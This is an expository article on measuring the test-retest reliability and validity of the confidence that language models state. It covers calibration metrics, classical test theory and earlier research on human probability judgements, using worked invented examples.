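# Test-retest reliability and validity of the confidence that language models state

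## Stated confidence, reliability and validity

Stated confidence, also called verbalised confidence, is the number or phrase a language model gives for how likely its own answer is to be right. A line of text in the prompt is enough to get it. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which presents a set of short factual questions called SimpleQA, prompts models for a best guess and a confidence "as a percentage". *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) instead shows the model its earlier answer and has it pick one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each standing for a tenth of the probability scale.

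Nobody can check every answer a language model gives, and a trustworthy confidence figure would show users which answers to check first. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* that users get this figure through the same text interface as the answer, so it is available even for commercial models whose internal probabilities they cannot see.

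Suppose a user asks a model what year the Suez Canal opened. The model answers 1869 and adds that it is 90% sure. The user starts a new conversation, with nothing carried over from the first, and asks again. The model still answers 1869, but this time it says it is 70% sure.

The model here is the assessor, the person or model that gives the estimate. A model counts as the same assessor only if its version and settings stay fixed, so a newer release is a different assessor, and so is the same release at another temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of each word is. Each conversation is an occasion, in which the question is asked separately and the assessor has no access to earlier replies. If the user had repeated the question in the same conversation, the model could have copied its earlier 90%, and the user would have learned nothing from the match.

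Reliability is the consistency of one assessor's estimates across occasions. The move from 90% to 70% is a small piece of evidence against it. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, adapts two standard varieties of reliability to language models. Test-retest reliability comes from repeating the identical question. In people, mood and fatigue disturb the second measurement; in models, Lin lists random sampling, small differences in floating-point arithmetic and updates that a provider makes without announcing them. (Strictly, an update of that kind changes the assessor, although the user may have no way to notice.)

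Parallel-forms reliability is the consistency of answers when the same question is asked in different words or on a different scale. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), for example, includes one prompt that asks for confidence between 0.0 and 1.0 and another that asks for it between 0 and 10. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), confidence on a scale of 0 to 100 had a correlation of 0.126 with confidence in a second format, below the minimum of 0.60 that the paper had set for calling the quantity stable. A low correlation between forms doesn't show whether test-retest reliability is also low, because a model could give the same figure every time for each form and still give different figures for the two forms.

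Validity is how well the estimates match whether the answers are right. The Suez exchange gives very little evidence of it. The canal did open in 1869, but a right answer is compatible with an estimate of 90%, 70% or even 20%. Measuring validity requires many questions, so that someone can count how often the answers given 90% were right.

### Four combinations

A model can do well or badly on each property, which gives four cases. Some invented numbers make them easier to compare.

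A model might be asked equal numbers of easy and hard questions and state 90% confidence on every easy one and 60% on every hard one. If it gives the same figures whenever it is asked again, and gets 90% of the easy questions and 60% of the hard ones right, its confidence is repeatable and matches its accuracy.

Suppose a model states 95% confidence on every question but answers only 60% of them correctly. A repeat test would find no variation in its stated confidence, even though that confidence is 35 points too high. This is systematic error, a shift in one direction that does not average out over repeated tests.

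*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites earlier work by Cacioli on models of 3 to 9 billion parameters (small by current standards) that had been trained to follow instructions. When asked for just a percentage, these models gave near-maximum confidence in more than 90% of cases, whether or not they were right. This crowding of confidence into a few high values is called saturation. A saturated model uses so few values that its stated confidence will tend to look steady on a retest, even if it doesn't track whether the answers are correct.

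A model could fail in the opposite way by stating a confidence of either 50% or 100%, chosen as if by coin toss, each time it answers a question, while being right 60% of the time. Its stated confidence would match across repetitions only by chance and would carry no information about which answers are right.

In the remaining case, the earlier model that stated the right confidence on easy and hard questions now adds or subtracts 10 points at random each time it is asked. It says 80% or 100% on easy questions and 50% or 70% on hard ones, so no single figure can be relied on to recur. Yet the average over many occasions settles at the right values, 90% and 60%, because random error averages out, unlike systematic error. Even on one occasion, the easy questions all get higher figures than the hard ones.

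Whether to call such estimates valid depends on how large their random error is and whether the user sees one estimate or an average. Lin takes the traditional view that an "unreliable instrument cannot be valid". The example suggests that validity is a matter of degree, since random error limits how closely single estimates can follow outcomes but does not eliminate the agreement.

### Measuring agreement with outcomes

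Validity has several measures, and they can disagree about the same model.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a model assigns 80% confidence to each of fifty answers, it is calibrated at that level if forty are right and overconfident if only thirty are.

Discrimination is the tendency of confidence to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones. A model whose confidence averages 85% on its right answers and 65% on its wrong ones discriminates between them to some extent, but a model that averages 85% on both does not. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on whether models can monitor their own performance, makes the same distinction and uses the psychologists' word "sensitivity" for discrimination.

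A model's stated confidence can be well calibrated without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. A model that states 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. If a model states 99% for every right answer and 95% for every wrong one, its confidence separates them perfectly, but anyone who read the 95% as the probability of being right would be badly misled.

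The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. A confidence of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the answer is right and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it is wrong, while 50% scores 0.25 either way. Calibration and discrimination both affect the score.

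Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration alone. The analyst groups answers with similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. For example, if a model gets seven of ten answers right at 90% confidence and six of ten right at 60% confidence, the gaps are 20 points and zero, so the ECE is 10 points, or 0.10.

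AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. If two right answers have 90% and 70% confidence, and two wrong ones have 80% and 50%, the right answer has higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Assigning confidence at random gives 0.5 on average. Halving every confidence figure would not change the AUROC, because only their order matters, but it would change the ECE, often by a lot.

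Here are the four invented models again, with the scores they would get on a single occasion over many questions.

| What the model states | Same figure when asked again? | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on easy questions, 60% on hard ones | Yes | 75% | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.165 |
| 95% on everything | Yes | 60% | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.363 |
| 80% or 100% on easy questions, 50% or 70% on hard ones, by chance | No | 75% | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.175 |
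| 50% or 100% on everything, by chance | No | 60% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.325 |

The random 10-point changes worsen the wobbling model's calibration somewhat and its Brier score very little. They don't affect its AUROC, because in this example they are never large enough to give a hard question higher confidence than an easy one. The steady 95% model has the worst Brier score of the four, worse even than the model that tosses a coin. None of the three scores measures whether a model states the same confidence when asked again. Measuring that requires repeating the questions and using a separate statistic, such as the intraclass correlation, which compares variation between questions with variation between repetitions. The intraclass correlation is undefined for the 95% model because its stated confidence never varies.

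### The other meaning of "reliability"

Readers who come to this literature from weather forecasting will find the word "reliability" already taken. Analysts there routinely split the Brier score into three parts, a practice that Siegert (2016), in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, calls standard in forecast verification:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

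The analyst groups together all forecasts that state the same probability. The reliability term is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and its observed frequency. It measures calibration and, despite its name, is better when lower. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's observed frequency and the overall frequency, so it is higher when forecasts separate likelier cases from less likely ones. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes and equals *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is the overall accuracy.

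The model that always says 95% is reliable in one sense and unreliable in the other. Its reliability term is (0.95 − 0.60)² = 0.1225, its resolution is zero because it has only one group, and its uncertainty is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24. The sum is 0.3625, the figure in the table before rounding. A psychologist running a repeat test would see perfectly consistent answers, while a meteorologist would call the model's reliability poor, and both would be using the word correctly. From here on, reliability means consistency across occasions, and calibration means the meteorologist's quantity.

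### Repeated answers and repeated confidence

A second confusion comes from answer agreement, a popular way of estimating a model's confidence without asking for it. The researcher asks the model the same question many times and counts how often it gives the same answer. Many papers call this self-consistency. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) defines it as the share of all sampled answers, including the main answer, that match the main answer. If a model answers 1869 and gives the same answer in seven of nine further samples, the agreement is 8 out of 10, or 0.8.

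This procedure and a test of reliability both repeat a question, but the procedure measures how often the answers agree, while the test measures how stable the stated confidence is. A model could answer 1869 on all ten occasions while its stated confidence varied between 55% and 95%. Its answers would agree perfectly, but its stated confidence would be unstable. It could also give ten different years, each with 90% confidence. The stated figure would then be constant, but each 90% would refer to a different claim. A repeat test therefore has to record the answer as well as the confidence.

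*Blind Spots* (2026), a study of small models on tasks done by typing commands into a computer terminal, repeats both the confidence question and the tasks. Before each task, the researchers ask the model five times for its probability of success and average the answers. They then estimate its true success rate from repeated attempts at the same tasks, which provides a basis for judging the stated confidence. The five separate estimates could also be used to test reliability, but their mean alone could not, because averaging removes the spread among them.

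Answer agreement also needs validation, like any other estimate of confidence. *Mind the Generation Process* (2025) does not use it even as a baseline, because it measures how often a model generates an answer, not how likely the answer is to be right. For example, a model that replies "3" to "1 + 1 = ?" in eight of ten samples gets a confidence of 0.8. This objection is slightly too strong as a general rule, since frequency may still be informative about correctness. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested this with 50 samples per question and found a weak positive relation between agreement and correctness in every condition. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time when at least 80% of the samples from GPT-4.1 (a 2025 model) agreed.

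Meyer and colleagues measured stated confidence and answer agreement on the same 99 trivia questions for two newer models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. They also held each answer fixed and asked for the confidence again with different wording. Stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than agreement among three extra samples did, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 against 0.765 and 0.790. All three extra samples repeated the mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Sonnet's eight. The exact values deserve little weight because there were so few errors, but the design separates quantities that other studies tend to conflate.

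### Where the approach came from

The idea of testing probability estimates for reliability and validity is much older than language models. Wallsten and Budescu (1983), in *Encoding Subjective Probabilities*, reviewed the methods decision analysts used to elicit people's probabilities, and argued that these were examples of the general methods psychologists use to scale any psychological variable. If so, psychometrics, the theory of psychological measurement, already had the tools for judging them. They sorted the evidence on nonexperts under reliability, internal consistency (whether a person's judgements fit together) and external validity, and reviewed the evidence on experts field by field.

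Later work continued the programme with people as the assessors. *Measurement Errors in Probability Judgments* compared a scale of 0 to 100 with two seven-point rating scales and concluded that the rating scales were just as reliable. *An evaluation of the reliability of probability judgments across response modes* compared numerical probabilities, pie diagrams and odds. According to its abstract, no comprehensive study of reliability yet existed, and this mattered because "reliability is a necessary condition for validity".

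## Why low reliability limits validity, and where the rule fails

The claim that validity requires reliability comes from classical test theory, which grew out of Charles Spearman's 1904 work on how measurement error weakens correlations. Psychologists developed the theory for test scores, but its algebra applies to any repeatable measurement, including a language model's stated confidence.

### The stable part and the random part

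Classical test theory treats every observed score as the sum of two parts. For a language model:

stated confidence = stable part + random error

The stable part, which psychologists call the true score, is the average confidence the model would state if asked the same question on infinitely many occasions. Random error is the difference between that average and the confidence it states on one occasion. Lee and Harris (2025) explain in *Reliability in Educational Measurement* that this definition rules out the "platonic" reading, in which the true score is the correct value of what the test is meant to measure. A model that always says 95% has a true score of 95% on every question, even if it gets 40% of them wrong.

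Because the stable part is an average, the errors around it must average zero. The theory also takes the errors to be uncorrelated with the stable parts, and the errors on one occasion to be uncorrelated with those on another. The two sources of variation then simply add up:

variance of stated confidence = variance of stable parts + variance of errors

Reliability is the share of the total that comes from the stable parts:

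reliability = variance of stable parts ÷ variance of stated confidence

The wobbling model from the earlier table averages 90% on easy questions and 60% on hard ones, but moves 10 points up or down at random each time. These stable averages lie 15 points either side of their mean of 75%, so their variance is 15² = 225. The variance of the errors is 10² = 100, so reliability is 225 ÷ (225 + 100), or about 0.69.

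Nobody can observe the stable parts directly, but under the theory's assumptions the same ratio equals the correlation between the figures from two occasions, because the two occasions share only the stable parts. A researcher can therefore estimate reliability by asking every question twice.

### The square-root limit

Now score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and suppose that the random errors have nothing to do with which answers are right. A correlation is a covariance (how far two quantities rise and fall together) divided by the two standard deviations. Random error leaves the covariance between confidence and correctness unchanged, but it makes the confidence figures more spread out, so the division gives a smaller result. The exact shrinkage is:

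correlation of stated confidence with correctness = correlation of stable part with correctness × √reliability

The correlation between stated confidence and correctness can't exceed the square root of reliability, since no correlation can be higher than 1. A reliability of 0.40 gives a limit of about 0.63, and a reliability of 0.69 gives about 0.83.

The limit is often much higher than the correlation a model would reach even without random error. The wobbling model's stable parts are perfectly calibrated, but they correlate at only 0.35 with correctness because the model gets some easy questions wrong and many hard ones right. Random error lowers this to 0.35 × 0.83 = 0.29. Inconsistency accounts for fairly little of the gap between 0.29 and 1, most of which comes from the difficulty of predicting individual answers.

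In *Drawing Conclusions about Reliability Without Measuring It*, Trafimow (2019) calls the limit a "truism" and uses it to infer reliability from an observed correlation. If an aviation researcher finds a correlation of 0.70 between pilots' scores on an ability index and their performance in a simulator, the reliabilities of the two measures must multiply to at least 0.49, even if nobody has tested either measure twice. A low correlation is ambiguous because the two things may be weakly related or the measures may be unreliable. Trafimow therefore thinks reviewers can reasonably ask for reliability data from anyone who claims that two things are not much related. Similarly, a researcher who asks a model each question once and finds that its confidence barely correlates with its accuracy cannot tell whether the model lacks useful information about its own accuracy or whether noise is hiding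 that information.

### When the answer key is wrong

So far the outcome has been free of error. Trafimow gives the full formula, which allows for error in both measurements:

observed correlation = correlation without random error × √(reliability of confidence × reliability of outcome)

Although an answer is either right or wrong, its recorded grade can be unreliable because the answer key may contain mistakes. Suppose a model gets half of its answers right, and mistakes in the key give a random 10% of all its answers the wrong grade. The recorded grades would have a correlation of 0.80 with actual correctness. Grades from two independent keys of this quality would have a correlation of 0.64 with each other, which is the reliability of the outcome. If the model's confidence has a reliability of 0.40, its correlation with the recorded grades can be at most √(0.40 × 0.64), or about 0.51. With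 a perfect key, the maximum would be about 0.63.

Errors in the answer key also distort calibration. A model that says 99% and is right 99% of the time would appear to be right only 89% of the time under the same key, and the researcher would report ten points of overconfidence that the model doesn't have. Running the model again wouldn't help, because the researcher would grade every run with the same faulty key.

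### The version for probabilities

Correlation, like AUROC, can stay high when confidence is badly miscalibrated. The Brier score reflects calibration too, and random error affects it in a simpler way. For an event whose outcome is fixed:

expected Brier score = (average estimate − outcome)² + variance of the estimates across occasions

This follows from treating each estimate as the average estimate plus an error. The squared difference between an estimate and the outcome is then the sum of three terms: the squared difference between the average and the outcome, the squared error, and twice the product of that difference and the error. Over many occasions the errors average zero, so the product term does too, and the average squared error is the variance of the estimates.

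For example, suppose a model forecasts an event at 0.6 on one occasion and 1.0 on another, and the event occurs. The two forecasts score 0.16 and 0, which average 0.08. The average forecast is 0.8, and its squared distance from the outcome is 0.2² = 0.04. Each forecast is 0.2 away from the average, so the variance is also 0.04, and the two parts add up to 0.08.

Inconsistency therefore worsens the score by exactly its own variance. In the earlier table, the wobbling model scored 0.175 and the otherwise identical steady model scored 0.165. The difference of 0.01 is the variance of an error of 0.1. For the model that chose between 50% and 100% by coin toss, inconsistency accounted for 0.0625 of its total score of 0.325. If that model had stated its average of 75% every time, it would still have scored 0.2625, because 75% is too high for a model that is right 60% of the time.

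Consistency can also accompany a worse score. A model that forecast the event in the example at 0.7 on every occasion would score 0.09, slightly worse than the 0.08 of the model that moved between 0.6 and 1.0. (The meteorologists' split groups forecasts of different events, whereas this one groups repeated forecasts of one event.)

### Random error that looks like overconfidence

Random error can also produce a pattern that researchers might mistake for a bias. For example, a model might face equal numbers of three kinds of question, which it gets right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time. Its stable confidence matches its accuracy on each kind, but each figure it states is 10 points too high or too low, with equal chances. A researcher who groups the answers by stated confidence would find the following.

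| Stated confidence | Where the answers come from | Share right | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% questions, error upwards | 80% | 10 points overconfident |
| 80% | 70% questions, error upwards | 70% | 10 points overconfident |
| 70% | 60% questions, error upwards, and 80% questions, error downwards | 70% | None |
| 60% | 70% questions, error downwards | 70% | 10 points underconfident |
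| 50% | 60% questions, error downwards | 60% | 10 points underconfident |

The model's stated confidence is not too high on average, but most of its highest figures were raised by random error. The answers with high confidence will therefore include more mistakes than a reader would expect from those figures.

Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, used this kind of reasoning to explain why two lines of research on people disagreed. Psychologists who studied how people revise their opinions compared the average judgement with the objective probability, and generally found underconfidence. Those who studied calibration grouped answers by stated probability, checked how many were right, and generally found overconfidence. Erev and his co-authors reanalysed three studies and showed that the same data could give either result, depending on the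 method of analysis. They then reproduced both effects with a model in which people report their true judgements with random error.

The same noise can produce underconfidence near the top of the probability scale. Suppose a model's underlying judgement is 95%, its accuracy on such questions is also 95%, and its errors are again 10 points in either direction. A downward error gives 85%, but an upward one stops at 100%. The average stated figure is therefore 92.5%, and a researcher who sorted the questions by their real difficulty would call the model underconfident.

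Repeating a test helps to tell noise from bias, because it shows how large the random error is. The model that always says 95% has no random error, so noise cannot explain its overconfidence. Comparing average confidence with accuracy also helps, because a general bias towards overconfidence would push average confidence above accuracy. In the table above, both are 70%.

To someone who sees only one answer, a stated 90% in the table means an 80% chance of being right, whatever the cause. But the cause matters for fixing the problem, because averaging reduces only noise.

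### Averaging several runs

If a researcher asks the same question several times and averages the stated confidence, the stable part stays as it was while the variance of the error shrinks in proportion to the number of runs. Putting this into the definition of reliability gives the Spearman–Brown formula, where *r* is the reliability of one run and *k* is the number of runs:

reliability of the average = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

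Spearman and William Brown each published on the subject in 1910. Lee and Harris describe how the formula was originally used to estimate the reliability of a whole test from the correlation between its two halves (*k* = 2). It also works for any number of runs. If a single run has a reliability of 0.60, five runs have a combined reliability of 3 ÷ 3.4, or about 0.88, and the limit on the correlation with correctness rises from 0.77 to 0.94.

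| Reliability of one run | Average of 2 runs | Average of 5 runs | Average of 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The first few extra runs help most. A model whose reliability starts at 0.40 needs 14 runs to reach 0.90, while one that starts at 0.80 needs three. These are predictions from the formula, and experiments are needed to show how much averaging improves real models' forecasts.

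Averaging cannot remove systematic error, because that error belongs to the stable part. Lee and Harris note that bias can reduce validity without affecting reliability. Bias that varies from case to case can even *increase* a reliability coefficient if the analyst counts it as part of the true score, as they think the analyst should. Suppose the wobbling model's average confidence on hard questions fell to 30% while its accuracy on them stayed at 60%. The stable parts would then be 30 points either side of their mean, and reliability would rise from 0.69 to 0.90, but the Brier score would worsen from 0.175 to 0.22.

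The error that averaging removes also depends on what changes between runs. If every run uses the same prompt, and that prompt raises confidence on history questions, the increase will recur in every run and count as part of the stable score. If the researcher also varies the wording, the same effect becomes error, and averaging over wordings will reduce it. Lee and Harris stress that no single definition of a repetition is always right. The investigator has to decide which conditions should vary, based on how people will use the scores. An ordinary test-retest coefficient leaves out variation between wordings, so it will usually overstate reliability if the user's wording is likely to differ from the researcher's.

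### A limit of degree

The maximum possible correlation between confidence and correctness rises smoothly with the reliability of confidence. The correlation can reach 0.81 when reliability is 0.65, and 0.87 when it is 0.75. Researchers nevertheless often treat reliability as a test that a measure passes or fails. Trafimow mentions 0.70 as the typical lower limit for acceptable reliability and openly uses it as an arbitrary standard.

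A fixed pass mark is also hard to defend because a reliability coefficient depends on the questions as well as the model. Lee and Harris make the equivalent point about exams, where the coefficient depends on which group of people takes the test. If the wobbling model were asked only questions on which its stable confidence was 80% or 70%, the variance of its stable parts would be 25, and its reliability would fall from 0.69 to 25 ÷ 125 = 0.20. Its stated confidence would still move 10 points either way, but its stable confidence would vary less between questions. The typical size of the error, which psychologists call the standard error of measurement, depends much less on the choice of questions and is 10 points in both cases.

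High reliability is never enough by itself to establish validity. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, Lin (2027) argues that good psychometric statistics don't establish what a score refers to, or whether it refers to anything. Lin warns, for instance, that training a model to be agreeable can narrow the range of its questionnaire answers and make different questions appear to measure the same trait more consistently than they do.

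Stated confidence is easier to validate than a questionnaire score for anxiety or extraversion. Lin distinguishes using a model as a tool, which requires accuracy, robustness to changes in the prompt and calibrated probabilities, from making claims about the model's psychology, which requires much more. Someone who wants to know which answers to check can treat confidence as a tool and compare it with the outcomes, without settling whether the model feels confident in any sense.

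### When the answer changes between runs

The square-root limit depends on the assumption that random error is unrelated to the outcome. This is reasonable when a person or a model estimates the probability of a fixed event, such as rain tomorrow. The assumption can fail badly when a model answers a question and then rates its own answer, because the answer may change from one run to the next.

A hypothetical model has an even chance of answering each question correctly on every run, regardless of its earlier answers. It states 90% confidence when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. A researcher asks it a large set of questions twice. Whatever confidence a question received on the first run, it is equally likely to receive 90% or 30% on the second, so the test-retest correlation is zero. According to the square-root rule, the correlation between confidence and correctness should also be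 zero. But that correlation and the AUROC are both 1, because every right answer gets 90% and every wrong one gets 30%.

The derivation goes wrong when it treats the variation between runs as noise. Over many runs, the model's average confidence is 60% on every question, so the stable parts don't vary between questions and the formula classifies all the variation as error. But this "error" is +30 points whenever the answer is right and −30 points whenever it is wrong, so it shows a user whether to trust the answer. Trafimow's reverse inference fails for the same reason, since an analyst who saw the perfect correlation would wrongly conclude that the test-retest reliability must be perfect too.

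In this case, averaging would worsen the model's Brier score from 0.05 on a single run to 0.26, because replacing each figure with the long-run average for that question would give every answer a confidence of 60%. This doesn't contradict the earlier split of the Brier score, which applies to one event with one outcome. "The answer 1869 is right" and "the answer 1896 is right" are different events, and a model should give them different probabilities.

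A real model is unlikely to change its answers this often, but the limit can still be misleading when answers change less often. Suppose the model always answers half of the questions correctly, with 90% confidence, and behaves as before on the other half. The test-retest correlation is then 0.33, which implies that the correlation between confidence and correctness can be at most 0.58, but the actual correlation is still 1.

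Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring the reliability of confidence in a particular answer to a particular question. They can show the model a fixed answer and ask several times how likely it is to be right, much as Meyer and colleagues held answers fixed when they changed the wording of the confidence question. They can also let the model answer afresh each time and compare confidence only between runs that gave the same answer. If the model in the example always gives 90% to the right answers and 30% to the wrong ones, it is perfectly reliable by either method, and the square-root limit no longer conflicts with its validity.

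Something similar can happen with forecasts when time passes between occasions. Lee and Harris list, among the assumptions behind a repeat test, that the true score does not change between the two tests. A model with access to the news might give a candidate a 40% chance of winning an election in March and 70% in October, and both estimates could be sensible. A low correlation between the two months' forecasts would then reflect new information.

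### The dispute over validity without reliability

Testing experts have argued about a related question since 1994, when Pamela Moss, a theorist of educational measurement, asked in an article whether there can be validity without reliability. She was concerned with portfolios and other assessments in which students do different tasks and readers judge the work as a whole. According to O'Neill (2024), in *Reframing Reliability for Writing Assessment*, Moss argued that reliability, understood as measured consistency among independent observations, requires much standardisation, and that standardised tests cannot capture some kinds of intellectual work. Schutz and Moss (2004), in *Reasonable Decisions in Portfolio Assessment*, later described the dilemma that richer evidence in a portfolio makes it harder to ensure that readers agree.

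Moss proposed that assessors could sometimes borrow from hermeneutics, the philosophy of interpretation. Readers who know the student's context would interpret the whole body of work and debate their disagreements, and they could change their minds. O'Neill emphasises that Moss did not want to abandon reliability altogether, although some writing teachers enthusiastically answered yes to her question.

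Mislevy (1994), in *Can There Be Reliability Without "Reliability"?*, replied that whether validity requires reliability depends on what "reliability" means. He argued that validity is possible without certain reliability statistics, such as correlations between raters, because those statistics suit only some problems. But if reliability means the credibility of the evidence for a particular conclusion, validity requires it, because someone who relies on untrustworthy evidence can reach a correct conclusion only by coincidence. Li (2003), in *The Resolution of Some Paradoxes Related to Reliability and Validity*, similarly blamed inconsistent definitions of reliability for unnecessary controversy and proposed a common meaning that did not depend on any one statistical model.

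*Theory Under Construction*, a chapter on writing assessment, reports that reliability remained a precondition for validity in mainstream measurement theory even after Moss challenged this rule.

Mislevy's distinction fits the model whose answers change between runs. Its test-retest correlation is zero, but that statistic is unsuitable because it compares confidence in different answers. Each confidence figure is still credible evidence about the answer it came with. The coin-tossing model's correlation would also be zero, but its figures are not evidence of anything. Portfolio readers usually have no independent record of how good a student's work is, so they must argue about whether their disagreements are informative. A researcher studying stated confidence can grade the answers to find out whether differences in confidence are informative.

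## Repeat tests of human probability judgements

Psychologists asked people the same probability questions twice, decades before anyone could try this on a language model. *An evaluation of the reliability of probability judgments across response modes* (Whitcomb, Önkal, Benson and Curley, 1993) reports one such test, designed to separate random changes in people's judgements from systematic ones, such as those due to practice. Earlier studies had not separated them.

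Participants stated probabilities as numbers, pie diagrams or odds. A judgement of 80%, for example, could be 0.8, a slice covering four fifths of the pie, or odds of 4 to 1.

### Four ways to compare two sessions

Two sets of judgements can differ in more than one way. Suppose a student answers five questions and states 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100%. The table shows three invented sets of replies to the same questions a week later.

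| Second session | Correlation | Mean absolute difference | Mean signed difference | Slope of regression line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 1.0 | 10 points | −10 points | 1.0 |
| 70, 60, 90, 80, 100 | 0.8 | 8 points | 0 | 0.8 |
| 70, 75, 80, 85, 90 | 1.0 | 6 points | 0 | 0.5 |

The student in the top row has become 10 points less confident about everything. The correlation is still perfect because a shift that affects all the answers equally doesn't change it, but the signed difference shows the shift. In the middle row, the figures have moved up and down with no overall trend. The signed difference is zero because the movements cancel, but the other three measures all show the inconsistency. In the bottom row, the student has pulled every figure halfway towards 80%. The regression line, which predicts the second figure from the first, shows this most clearly. If nothing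 had changed, it would have a slope of 1 and an intercept of zero.

Other fields that repeat measurements make similar distinctions. Hopkins's *Measures of Reliability in Sports Medicine and Science* lists the main measures of reliability as random variation within a person, systematic change in the mean, and the correlation between test and retest.

A slope below 1 is weaker evidence of a systematic change than it may seem. When judgements are equally spread out in both sessions, the slope equals the correlation, as in the middle row of the table. A correlation of 0.7 would then produce a slope of 0.7 even if the sessions differed only by random error.

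Whitcomb and colleagues found that people's probability judgements were reliable with all three response methods and on every measure of reliability in the study. The stated probabilities still fell by a small but statistically significant amount over time. Judgements can be reliable despite such a shift because it can leave the differences between questions much the same, as in the top row of the table.

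### What half a scale does to a correlation

When a question has two possible answers, a researcher can ask for the probability that the chosen answer is right. A guess has a 50% chance of being right, so the scale runs only from 50% to 100%. This tends to lower the retest correlation, because the stated probabilities can vary less between questions.

To estimate the size of this effect, suppose a student's stable judgements average 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and her random error has a standard deviation of 0.06. Her first and second judgements of the same question would then differ by about 0.068 on average, and her reliability would be 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.0036), or about 0.74.

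Suppose the researcher instead asks for the probability that the *first* of the two answers is right, so that the scale runs from 0 to 1. When the student favours the second answer, her 0.7 becomes 0.3. If she favours each answer equally often, her judgements now average 0.5, and their variance rises from 0.01 to 0.05. Her reliability rises to 0.05 ÷ 0.0536, or about 0.93, even though the error is the same size as before. A lower correlation in a study that used half the scale than in one that used the full scale therefore does not by itself show that the people in the first study were less consistent.

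The shorter scale can also hide a change of mind. If a student gives one answer a probability of 0.6 and a week later gives the other answer 0.6, she has stated the same figure twice, but on the full scale her judgement has gone from 0.6 to 0.4.

*Measurement Errors in Probability Judgments* examined the error that comes from the response scale itself, using statistical models that separate random error from the systematic effects of each method. In two sets of data, a probability scale from 0 to 100 had more of both kinds of error than two seven-point rating scales did, even though it gave people more values to choose from. The results from the different scales were still highly correlated.

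### How much inconsistency adds to a poor score

The people Whitcomb and colleagues tested judged probabilities reliably but were overconfident, at least at first. A repeat test can help show how much of a poor score comes from inconsistency and how much from other causes. Suppose some students take a test of two-choice questions twice, and their Brier scores average 0.22. They would have scored 0.25 by saying 50% every time, so their knowledge improved their score by only 0.03.

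A person who stated 67% confidence on every question and was right 67% of the time would also score about 0.22. The students may have answered more than 67% of the questions correctly but scored no better because they were overconfident.

If the mean absolute difference between the two sessions is 0.08, the students' inconsistency could have added at most 0.02 to their poor Brier score. A student who keeps the same answer can't change their stated confidence by more than 0.5 on this scale, so the mean squared change is at most half the mean absolute change, or 0.04. Each change contains the errors from both sessions, so the error variance in one session, which is the most that random error could have added to the score, is at most half of that, or 0.02. If the changes were normally distributed around zero, the error variance would be about 0.005.

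Even in the worst case, removing all the random error would improve the score only from 0.22 to 0.20. The remaining 0.20 must come from what the students didn't know and from how they translated what they did know into probabilities.

### Selection and vagueness

An average retest correlation can mislead if a researcher averages only the people who appear most consistent. This selection raises the average even if everyone is equally consistent, because some people will look more consistent than others by luck. Suppose 36 people all have a true reliability of 0.70, and a researcher estimates each person's reliability from 25 repeated questions. The 15 highest estimates would average about 0.78. If some people really are more consistent than others, the selection raises the average further.

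In their 1983 review, Wallsten and Budescu related the evidence to the view that subjective probabilities are vague. On this view, people asked for a single number may have only a rough range in mind, such as "somewhere between 60% and 75%", and may pick a different point in that range each time. Differences between their answers across sessions would then partly reflect the width of the range, and asking for a more exact number would not make their opinion more exact.

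### Memory, learning and practice

People bring some problems to a repeat test that a thermometer does not. The most obvious is that they may remember what they said.

A student who recalls giving 80% may simply say 80% again. The random error from the first session then reappears in the second, which breaks the assumption that errors on different occasions are unrelated. Suppose a person's judgements would have a correlation of 0.60 if she formed each one afresh, but she remembers a quarter of her earlier figures and copies them. The correlation becomes 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.70. The extra 0.10 reflects her memory, and a researcher who saw only the correlation would have no way to tell. (A language model that starts each conversation afresh has no earlier figure to copy.)

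Leaving more time between sessions weakens people's memory of their first answers, but it also gives them time to learn. A student who was 60% sure that the Suez Canal opened in 1869 might look it up and be certain by the next session. Changes like this would lower the retest correlation even though they happen for a good reason.

Practice is a different case, because the questions themselves can change how people use the scale. The downward drift in the 1993 study seems to have come from practice. Whitcomb and colleagues linked it to a decrease in overconfidence during the experiment. People's later figures were systematically lower than their earlier ones, and this was a change in the right direction. The same change would reduce their score on a test that measured only consistency.

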